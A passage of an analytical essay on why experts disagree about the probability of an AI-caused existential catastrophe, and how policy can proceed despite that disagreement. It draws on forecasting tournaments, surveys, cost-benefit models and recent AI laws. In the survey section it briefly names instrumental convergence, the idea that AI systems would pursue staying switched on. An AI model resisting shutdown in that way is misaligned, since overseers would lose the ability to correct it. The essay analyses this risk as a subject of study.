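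Rosenberg and colleagues take this as substantial evidence that the groups disagree less over a longer period and a wider range of outcomes. On a logarithmic scale, about three quarters of the narrowing comes from including less extreme outcomes. The concerned group's median for an existential catastrophe by 2100 was 167 times the sceptics'. For the broader set of outcomes by the same date, the ratio was less than five, and extending the period to a thousand years reduced it to 1.3. The groups still disagreed widely about whether AI would kill more than 60% of humanity before 2100, with medians of 1% and 32%.

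### Which claim is extraordinary

Both groups accepted that extraordinary claims require extraordinary evidence, but they disagreed about which claims were extraordinary. The sceptics started from the observations that the world usually changes slowly and that humans have survived for hundreds of thousands of years. The concerned group pointed out that many large mammals died out after humans, a more intelligent species, reached their continents.

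One participant noticed that one side also multiplies the probabilities of the steps needed for extinction, while the other multiplies those of the steps needed for survival. If extinction requires four things to go wrong, each with a 20% chance, its probability is 0.2⁴, or 0.16%. If survival requires three things to go right, each with a 90% chance, the probability of extinction is 1 − 0.9³, or about 27%. These made-up numbers come close to the two groups' medians, and neither calculation uses evidence about AI that the other side lacks.

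The concerned group also put more trust in theoretical arguments with many steps. One commenter on the Forecasting Research Institute's post suggested that this might not be due to temperament, because anyone who predicts a break with history has to explain why it will happen, while a sceptic can point to the past. Another replied that long arguments about the future are usually wrong, whatever the reason for making them. The evidence for this fourth hypothesis is weaker than for the others because it consists mostly of the organisers' observations of the debate.

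### What forecasters missed by 2025

Track records might narrow disagreement that argument did not, by showing whose judgment to trust. By mid-2025, 38 of the tournament's 172 questions had known answers, on subjects including AI tests, renewable energy and nuclear weapons. The Forecasting Research Institute's *Assessing Near-Term Accuracy in the Existential Risk Persuasion Tournament* reports that superforecasters and experts were about equally accurate overall.

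Superforecasters and experts both underestimated how fast AI would progress. In 2022, superforecasters expected AI to win gold at the International Mathematical Olympiad in 2035, and experts expected it in 2030. AI systems reached the gold-medal standard in 2025. Superforecasters had given an average probability of 9.7% to the AI results that occurred, among those they were asked to forecast, and experts had given 24.6%, according to the Longterm Wiki, a reference site.

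These misses count against the sceptics' assumption that technology usually takes longer than enthusiasts expect. They are weaker evidence about extinction, because someone who is wrong about the speed of progress can still be right that AI won't kill everyone. The Forecasting Research Institute also checked whether short-term accuracy was related to views on long-term risk. It found no such relationship among the experts, so their track records give no clear reason to prefer either high or low estimates of the danger.

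A modest correlation could have gone undetected. With 80 experts, a correlation has to reach about 0.22 to be distinguishable from chance, and with only the 32 AI specialists it has to reach about 0.35. Still, the result is consistent with the adversarial collaboration, in which expectations about 2030 explained little of the disagreement about 2100. It also means weighting experts by their short-term accuracy, as the ice-sheet studies did, would probably not settle the dispute about extinction.

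### Whether sceptics just haven't heard the arguments

Severin Field's survey, *Why do Experts Disagree on Existential Risk and P(doom)?*, raises the possibility that many AI researchers are sceptical because they don't know the arguments. Field emailed 1,090 people, mostly people with papers at a leading AI conference, and 111 responded. Of these, 63% had at most heard of "instrumental convergence", the idea that AI systems with very different goals would tend to pursue the same intermediate ones, such as staying switched on.

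Experts who knew the term better were less likely to think that people overstate catastrophic risks. The correlation was −0.23, so differences in familiarity could account for about 5% of the variation in that belief. The difference was larger for "scalable oversight", or ways of supervising AI systems more capable than their supervisors. Only 15% of those who knew that term well agreed that we can always just turn off an AI that behaves badly, compared with 41% of the others.

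Field suggests that some scepticism comes from unfamiliarity rather than real disagreement. But people who already worry about AI are also more likely to read about its dangers, and some of them make it their job. About 9% of the respondents were safety researchers, most of them from the fellowship programme that funded the survey. On a scale from 1 to 5, they averaged 1.57 for agreement that catastrophic risks are overstated, while everyone else averaged about 3.3. If they also rated their knowledge of instrumental convergence two points higher than the others did, and both ratings had a standard deviation of 1.2 across the whole sample, this group alone would produce a correlation of about −0.2 between knowing the term and agreeing that the risks are overstated. That would be true even if knowing the term made no difference to anyone else's views.

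The same survey included an experiment that tests cause and effect more directly. Field randomly assigned respondents to read one of four short texts. Three warned about dangerous technology, and the fourth was a news article that didn't mention existential risk. Afterwards respondents were slightly more concerned, but the change was too small to rule out chance. The reading took less than five minutes, so the result doesn't show that longer education would fail.

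The sceptics in the adversarial collaboration spent much longer learning the arguments, but their median estimate rose only from 0.10% to 0.12%. However, the organisers had picked them because their estimates were still low after months of tournament debate, which excluded anyone the arguments had already persuaded. The audience at Soares's Harvard talk raised its estimates considerably in an hour, but they had chosen to attend and heard mainly one side. Learning the arguments probably changes some minds, but the correlation in Field's survey could arise largely because worried people seek the arguments out.

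### Why the disagreement lasts

*The Unilateralist's Curse and the Case for a Principle of Conformity* cites a proof by Robert Aumann that perfectly rational people who started from the same probabilities can't go on disagreeing if they know each other's current estimates and know that they are all rational. The participants in the adversarial collaboration knew each other's estimates, but they started from different assumptions and often distrusted each other's reasoning.

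People who start with different probabilities can remain far apart even when they interpret new evidence the same way. Suppose a sceptic puts the probability of an AI catastrophe at 0.1% and a concerned person puts it at 25%. Something then happens that both consider ten times as likely if AI is going to cause a catastrophe as if it isn't. The sceptic should move to about 1% and the concerned person to about 77%, which roughly triples the gap in percentage points. The concerned person's odds are still about 333 times the sceptic's, because both have multiplied their odds by ten.

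The lack of a base rate lets people choose their starting point more freely, but it poorly explains any disagreement specific to AI, because human extinction from nuclear war or an engineered pandemic has no base rate either. Different views of how fast society changes explain more. The two groups gave nearly the same probability of very capable AI by 2100, but their dates for AI becoming the main force in the world were 405 years apart.

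*Why They Disagree*, a working paper from the business school INSEAD about AI debates on a podcast, sorts the points of contention into definitional, factual, causal and moral premises. The adversarial collaboration gave everyone the same definition of catastrophe, and its near-term questions were mostly about facts. Much of the remaining disagreement was about causal premises, such as whether a capable AI would develop dangerous goals and whether society would respond in time.

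People who are worried about AI go into safety research and then spend their time with colleagues who share their concerns. This self-selection helps keep the camps apart, but it doesn't show which one is right.

It is also not unusual for adversaries to finish a collaboration without agreeing. *Reflections on adversarial collaboration from the adversaries* reports that about 34% of researchers who had taken part in such projects said that beliefs had shifted, 24% said they hadn't, and 41% said it was complicated. The AI participants' failure to converge is therefore weak evidence that disagreement about AI is especially hard to resolve. A stronger test would repeat the exercise with people who disagree just as widely about another danger, which Rosenberg and colleagues list among their open questions.

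### The spread in numbers

Every sceptic gave a lower estimate than every concerned participant, both before and after the project, so the two groups' medians are also the quartiles of the whole panel. The organisers chose people because they disagreed, so the first two ratios can't be compared with those from surveys of a profession. The last row is a rough estimate from the lowest and highest of 11 answers.

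| Existential catastrophe from AI by 2100 | Median | Middle half | Quartile ratio | Standard deviation of logarithms |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| All 22 participants, before the project | 3.5% | 0.10% to 25% | 250 | about 1.8 |
| All 22 participants, after the project | 2.2% | 0.12% to 20% | 167 | about 1.6 |
| The 11 concerned participants, after the project | 20% | not published | about 4 | about 0.4 |

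## What policy should do when experts are far apart

Neither eight weeks of argument nor three years of checking forecasts brought the two sides much closer, so governments have to decide what to do about AI while the experts still disagree. Some people want to keep the experts' probabilities out of policy, while others want to average them and weigh costs against benefits. A third group looks for measures that make sense whoever is right, and a fourth would stop AI development because the possible loss is so large.

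### The case for ignoring the probabilities

Narayanan and Kapoor (2024), in *AI existential risk probabilities are too unreliable to inform policy*, argue that a government should restrict people's freedom only for reasons it can explain to them. Car insurers can point to past accidents. Asteroid researchers can count thousands of small impacts, work out how often large ones should happen, and use data from nuclear tests to estimate how big an impact would ruin agriculture. AI forecasters have no comparable record or tested theory, so Narayanan and Kapoor regard the forecasts as guesses. They cite the 2022 tournament, in which the middle half of the AI experts' estimates of extinction by 2100 ran from 0.25% to 12%. The upper quartile is 48 times the lower, a higher ratio than the rough figure of 30 given earlier.

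Narayanan and Kapoor also doubt that track records can show which forecasters to trust. Suppose two forecasters know the true probability of every event, but one never gives an answer below 1%. Narayanan and Kapoor calculate that it would take around 100 million forecasts to be 95% sure that the better forecaster gets the better score. The number is that high largely because they assume the two forecast different events. If both forecasters are given the same events, about 100,000 events are enough, and only about 1,000 of those need a true probability below 1%. That is still far more rare events than anyone has collected for AI.

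Narayanan and Kapoor suspect that the risk estimates are too high. People who worry about AI are more likely to take up forecasting its dangers, and a common scoring rule gives an infinite penalty for putting 0% on something that happens, so an unsure forecaster does better to guess too high than too low. They set aside the reasons why forecasts might be too low because, in their view, people who want restrictions carry the burden of proof. That is a political principle, and someone who thinks a government's first duty is to prevent mass deaths could instead place the burden on people who oppose restrictions.

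A reader of the essay commented that if nobody can estimate the risk, it is hard to see what justifies the essay's confidence that restricting AI development would probably increase it. The essay favors policies that help even if the risk is negligible, and the reader asked whether policies shouldn't also help if the risk is high.

Hickman, who works for the forecasting site Metaculus, defends the use of numbers in *A Case for Nuanced Risk Assessment* (2024). She points out that "negligible" is also an estimate, only a vaguer one. In one of her examples, a person puts the risk from AI at one in a million and the chance of an AI-enabled cyberattack shutting down the US power grid at 1%. If the attack happened, the person would raise the risk to one in 1,000. These numbers contradict each other, because a 1% chance of a one-in-1,000 risk implies a risk of at least one in 100,000, ten times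 the person's current estimate. Hickman doesn't mention the contradiction, but it helps her case, because no one could have detected it if the person had only called the risk "negligible".

Stating a risk as a number doesn't guarantee that people will understand it, though. Narayanan and Kapoor mention that Lina Khan, then head of the US Federal Trade Commission, called herself a techno-optimist because she put the probability of doom at only 15%.

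### Putting an estimate into a cost-benefit calculation

Shulman and Thornley, in *How Much Should Governments Pay to Prevent Catastrophes?*, treat catastrophes like any other safety problem. US agencies put a price on preventing a death, based on what people pay to avoid small risks. Shulman and Thornley list measures against nuclear war, pandemics and AI disasters that would cost less than $400 billion over a decade, and assume these would cut the chance of a catastrophe with at least five billion deaths by 0.1 percentage points. That would save about 181,500 American lives on average. At $7 million per life, the low end of the US Department of Transportation's range, the benefit is worth $1.27 trillion, or $646 billion after discounting for a ten-year wait. Under assumptions they consider more realistic, the benefits are over 20 times the costs.

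This calculation counts only American lives and gives no extra weight to the survival of humanity, so a voter who cares about neither foreigners nor future generations could accept it. It also doesn't require an exact probability, because the measures break even once they cut the risk by about 0.06 percentage points.

But even a small cut is impossible if the total risk is smaller still. Shulman and Thornley start from a total risk of about 1.85% per decade, so the measures break even if they remove a thirtieth of it. Someone who puts the total at 0.05% would reject the measures even if they removed all of it. The assumed cut of 0.1 percentage points is also a judgment with little evidence behind it, the kind of number Narayanan and Kapoor object to.

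Jones (2025), in *How Much Should We Spend to Reduce A.I.'s Existential Risk?*, estimates the share of gross domestic product (GDP) a country should spend on reducing this risk. If a life is valued at $10 million, avoiding a 1% risk of death is worth $100,000 per person, more than a year's GDP per person in the United States. His central case assumes a 1% risk of extinction over the next decade. It also assumes that spending could remove at most half of that risk, and that spending an entire year's GDP would remove half of the removable part. Under these assumptions, the best budget is 15.8% of GDP every year.

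The best budget depends heavily on the risk. It is 8.3% of GDP at a risk of 0.5% and zero at 0.1%. With Jones's other assumptions at their central values, spending becomes worthwhile at a risk of about 0.24%. When he drew the risk at random between 0% and 2% and varied the other assumptions too, the best budget averaged 8.1% of GDP but was zero in a third of the 10 million runs. That average isn't a recommended budget, because each run calculates the best spending for a government that knows the true values, and real governments don't know them.

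*How much is reducing catastrophic and extinction risk worth, assuming XPT forecasts?* similarly concludes that even the fairly low forecasts from the 2022 tournament would justify high spending if cost-effective measures exist.

### Three experts and one measure

Suppose a catastrophe would do $100 trillion of damage, and three experts put its probability at 0.1%, 5% and 40%. A safety measure costs $50 billion and would remove a tenth of the risk, however large the risk is. It breaks even when

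probability × 1/10 × $100 trillion = $50 billion

which gives a probability of 0.5%. The measure is worth $10 billion to the first expert, $500 billion to the second and $4 trillion to the third. The first would reject it and the other two would buy it.

All three would buy the measure if it cost less than $10 billion and reject it if it cost more than $4 trillion. Their probabilities differ by a factor of 400, but this affects their decisions only if the cost is between those two amounts.

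A government that considers the three experts equally likely to be right should use the average of their probabilities, about 15%. At that probability the measure is worth $1.5 trillion and costs $50 billion, so the government should buy it. If the government considers the other two experts equally likely to be right, it should reject the measure only if it is more than 98% sure that the first expert is right.

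Finding out who is right would help only if the answer changed the decision. At $50 billion, that happens only if the first expert is right. The government would then cancel the measure and save $50 billion minus the $10 billion it was worth. The chance of this is one in three, so the answer is worth

1/3 × ($50 billion − $10 billion) = $13 billion

The table repeats the calculation for other prices.

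| Cost of the measure | Break-even probability | Experts who would buy it | Decision using the average | Value of learning who is right |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| $5 billion | 0.05% | all three | buy | nothing |
| $50 billion | 0.5% | those who say 5% and 40% | buy | $13 billion |
| $1 trillion | 10% | the one who says 40% | buy | $497 billion |
| $2 trillion | 20% | the one who says 40% | reject | $667 billion |
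| $5 trillion | 50% | none | reject | nothing |

Research into the size of the risk is therefore most valuable when the measures are expensive. For cheap measures, waiting for the results can easily cost more than it gains. If a year's delay loses a tenth of the measure's benefit, it costs about $150 billion on average. Knowing the size of the risk is worth much less than that when the measure costs $50 billion, but more when it costs $1 trillion.

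The figures in the last column are upper limits because they assume research settles the question. The most promising question in the adversarial collaboration would have reduced expected disagreement by only about 5%.

The example also assumes that the measure works. Suppose it has a 45% chance of backfiring and raising the risk by a tenth instead of lowering it by a tenth. On average it then removes only a hundredth of the risk, and the break-even probability at $50 billion rises from 0.5% to 5%. If the chance of backfiring is 50%, the measure isn't worth buying however high the risk is. Experts may therefore need to settle whether a policy would help before they argue about the size of the danger.

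An expert's probability doesn't show how much difference a policy would make, as another commenter on Narayanan and Kapoor's essay pointed out. Astronomers can estimate the risk of an asteroid impact assuming nobody tries to deflect it. AI has no obvious equivalent baseline, because customers want controllable systems and companies work on that anyway. Someone who says 5% may be assuming strict regulation, and might say 20% without it. Sarma and colleagues recommend asking forecasters how the outcome would change under different policies.

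### When to leave the experts' answers uncombined

David Keith, who conducted the 1995 climate interviews with Morgan, thought that analysts should often avoid averaging experts' judgments. In *When is it appropriate to combine expert judgments?* (1996), he argued that difficulty in combining judgments is a warning sign, and that analysts should respond by looking for another kind of policy analysis instead of a better formula. In his view, climate analysts too often worked as if they were advising a benevolent world dictator who needed one number for one cost-benefit calculation. Real decisions involve many governments with different interests, and climate change affects them differently.

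His objection applies well to AI. A single national regulator could use the average of 15%, but an international agreement needs the consent of governments that may trust different experts. They don't have to agree on a probability if the measure is a small enough burden that each of them wants it.

Morgan also prefers to show the range of opinion, and warns that if experts have very different theories, the combined answer may represent nobody's view. He warns most firmly against combining answers before they go into a further calculation in which the inputs interact. Suppose one expert gives a 10% chance that dangerous AI will arrive and a 10% chance that it will then cause a catastrophe, while another gives 90% to both. Their overall probabilities are 1% and 81%, which average 41%. An analyst who averages each input first gets 50% × 50%, or 25%. That figure is too low because it also combines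 each expert's chance of arrival with the other's chance of catastrophe.

In his 2014 paper, *Use (and abuse) of expert elicitation in support of decision making*, Morgan sets conditions for elicitation in public policy. It should build on the best available research, not serve as a cheap substitute for it, and organisers should use it only when policymakers must decide before enough is known. Somebody must also have predictive expertise. AI meets the timing condition, since companies are building stronger systems now. It is much less clear that anyone has predictive expertise about AI catastrophes than about next year's AI test scores.

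### Measures that make sense whoever is right

Instead of averaging the experts' probabilities, a government can choose the policy with the smallest maximum regret. The regret of a choice is how much worse it is than the best available choice if a given expert is right. Suppose the measure in the example costs $2 trillion. If the government buys it and the first expert is right, the regret is $1.99 trillion. If the government rejects it and the third expert is right, the regret is $2 trillion. This rule therefore narrowly favors buying the measure, although the average probability favors rejecting it.

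The regret rule needs no weights, but it gives the most extreme expert great influence. On a hypothetical panel of 300 people, 100 give each of the three answers. If one more person joins and says 90%, the average barely changes, but the highest price acceptable under the rule rises from about $2 trillion to $4.5 trillion. Someone therefore still has to decide whose opinion is reasonable enough to count.

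In *AI as Normal Technology*, published by the Knight First Amendment Institute, Narayanan and Kapoor recommend policies that stay helpful, or at least harmless, if the paper's main assumptions turn out to be wrong. Their examples include early warning systems, whistleblower protection, mandatory reports of harmful incidents, and more technical expertise in government. They also want companies to screen orders for synthetic genetic material, which helps against biological attacks whether or not the attacker used AI.

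But not every policy works under every view. Narayanan and Kapoor also want to encourage competition, including through models that anyone can download. They admit that this could make a superintelligent system harder to control, but cautiously recommend it. If powerful AI were limited to a few companies, governments could watch them more easily, but a single flaw would affect everyone who relies on their models, and a leak could defeat the policy. Policymakers choosing between these approaches have to judge which danger is greater.

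Sarma and colleagues at RAND compare the problem to military planning, where defence planners prepare for a war over Taiwan without first agreeing on how likely it is. The researchers suggest that governments prepare for several AI futures and decide in advance which events would trigger a change of course, such as AI completing software projects that take several weeks, or automating more than half of AI research. People with different forecasts could then agree on a plan today, if they can also agree on what to do when a trigger is reached. The plan would fail if a catastrophe came before any trigger, or too soon after one for governments to respond.

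### When the loss would be permanent

Supporters of precaution reply that a society can recover from spending too much on safety but can't recover from extinction. *Understanding as an Explicit and Assessable Component of Frontier AI Safety Decisions* (2026) describes the two mistakes governments could make in responding to Yudkowsky and Soares's warning about superintelligence. A draft treaty would have governments halt progress towards superintelligence because nobody knows when further work would produce it. If they refuse to sign and the warning is right, humanity dies out. If they sign and the warning is wrong, they lose economic, scientific and medical benefits, and may fall behind countries that keep building.

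This is a good reason to demand more safety than an ordinary cost-benefit calculation would. A government can lift a ban later, though some of the harm would be permanent, since some people would die of diseases that better AI might have cured. The argument fails if it assumes extinction is infinitely bad, because then any probability above zero justifies any sacrifice, and the difference between 0.1% and 40% no longer matters. A government also couldn't choose between two policies that each carry some risk of extinction, because both would look infinitely bad. Shulman and Thornley reject policies that demand extreme sacrifices for tiny reductions in risk, partly because voters wouldn't keep supporting them.

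A more workable form of precaution sets a level of risk that society won't accept. Saeri and colleagues write that most frameworks for governing risk wouldn't accept a 10% chance of catastrophe. Experts in their Delphi study put several AI risks above that level, even with safeguards. Such a limit avoids comparing lives with money, but a regulator still needs to estimate a probability to know whether a company exceeds it.

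In the Knight First Amendment Institute's *Do AI Risks Require Extraordinary Government Intervention?*, Kapoor and Narayanan accept that precaution is sometimes right but want a stronger justification for it. They are especially wary of restrictions that burden people who didn't cause the harm or that bypass normal lawmaking. The US government once limited exports of encryption software because criminals might use it. Courts and later administrations lifted most of the restrictions, and encryption now protects online banking and shopping. The example shows that precaution can do large hidden harm, although the encryption case did not involve fears of human extinction.

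### What regulators and lawmakers do

Nuclear regulators can't wait for seismologists to agree, so their guidance specifies how to combine expert opinions. In 1997 the US Nuclear Regulatory Commission based the design of new reactors on shaking with a median estimated frequency of once in 100,000 years. The Livermore and EPRI studies had roughly agreed on the median. The commission's 2007 guidance uses the mean instead. Engineers start from shaking with a mean estimated frequency of once in 10,000 years and add a margin where rarer earthquakes would be much stronger.

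The change from the median to the mean can matter a lot when experts disagree. The estimates from the five earthquake experts described earlier had a median of 10 dangerous shakes in a million years and a mean of 2,024. A plant built to withstand exactly that level of shaking would just meet the 1997 standard. Under the 2007 guidance, the mean frequency would be about 20 times too high, and the plant would have to be stronger.

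The Intergovernmental Panel on Climate Change reports the likelihood of a result separately from its confidence in that result, which depends on how good the evidence is and how well it agrees. For very high emissions, the panel's 2021 assessment gave a likely sea-level rise of 0.63 to 1.01 metres by 2100. The panel added, with low confidence, that it couldn't rule out a rise approaching 2 metres because scientists don't understand some ice-sheet processes well enough. A town planning a car park by the sea can use the likely range, while the builders of a nuclear plant there should also consider the higher figure.

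Like the climate assessments, the International AI Safety Report 2026 reviews the evidence and describes where experts disagree. It doesn't settle on a probability that people will lose control of AI or recommend specific policies. It describes an evidence dilemma, in which governments that act early may choose useless or harmful rules, while those that wait for proof may act too late.

Recent laws on the most capable AI models also don't require legislators to decide whether the chance of extinction is 0.1% or 40%. California's SB 53, passed in 2025, requires large developers to publish how they assess and manage catastrophic risks, and to report critical safety incidents to the state, usually within 15 days. It defines a catastrophe as a single incident that causes more than 50 deaths or serious injuries, or over $1 billion in damage. New York's RAISE Act imposes similar duties, with a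 72-hour deadline for reports. The European Union's AI Act requires companies with the most powerful general-purpose models to assess and reduce large-scale risks and report serious incidents.

This approach suits the worked example, in which cheap measures are worth taking whichever estimate is right. Reports can also give sceptics and worried experts the same facts to argue about. But if the expert who says 40% is right, publishing safety plans and reporting accidents is far too little, and lawmakers who stop there are in practice siding with the lower estimates. The laws also depend on warnings before a disaster, and a system whose first failure is very large would leave no earlier incidents to report.

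### What disagreement says about the size of the risk

Disagreement among experts doesn't mean the danger is small, and the tipping-point researchers warned against drawing that conclusion. In the example, a government that acts as if the risk were 0.1% needs an argument against the other two experts' estimates. Agreement wouldn't prove safety either. Morgan notes that for more than two decades, physicists' recommended values for the speed of light came with error ranges that excluded today's best measurement.

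Wide disagreement among experts does not by itself mean that a danger is large, though some people conclude that it must be because even the experts don't understand it. Suppose three experts put the chance of some disaster at 0.0001%, 0.001% and 0.01%. Their estimates differ by a factor of 100, but the average is below 0.004%, and none of them would spend $50 billion on the measure in the example. The average for AI is high because some experts gave high estimates, not because the estimates are far apart.

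In *Beyond P(doom) for AI Risk*, Lohn (2026) shows how ignorance can make a danger look larger. He imagines a six-sided die with only three sides revealed, one with a star and two blank. The chance of rolling a star is at least one in six, and it would be four in six if all three hidden sides had stars. He calls the lower number belief and the upper one plausibility, and suggests that high plausibility may justify more aggressive policy on AI.

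Plausibility is also high for any claim that nobody has studied. If all six sides of the die were hidden, a star and a blank would each have a plausibility of 100%. The combined figures depend heavily on how an analyst interprets the experts' answers. In one of Lohn's examples, two experts are 15% and 20% sure of a catastrophe. If the analyst treats the remaining probability as ignorance, their combined belief in a catastrophe is 32%. If the analyst treats it as belief that there will be no catastrophe, the combined figure falls to 3% or 4%, depending on the rule used to combine the answers.

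He suggests that when experts give a probability, policymakers should also ask how strong the evidence is for and against a catastrophe. An expert who says 25% because there is hardly any evidence is more likely to change their mind when new evidence arrives than one who says 25% after finding much evidence on both sides. A government that relies on an estimate based on little evidence therefore has more reason to choose measures it can later tighten or undo.
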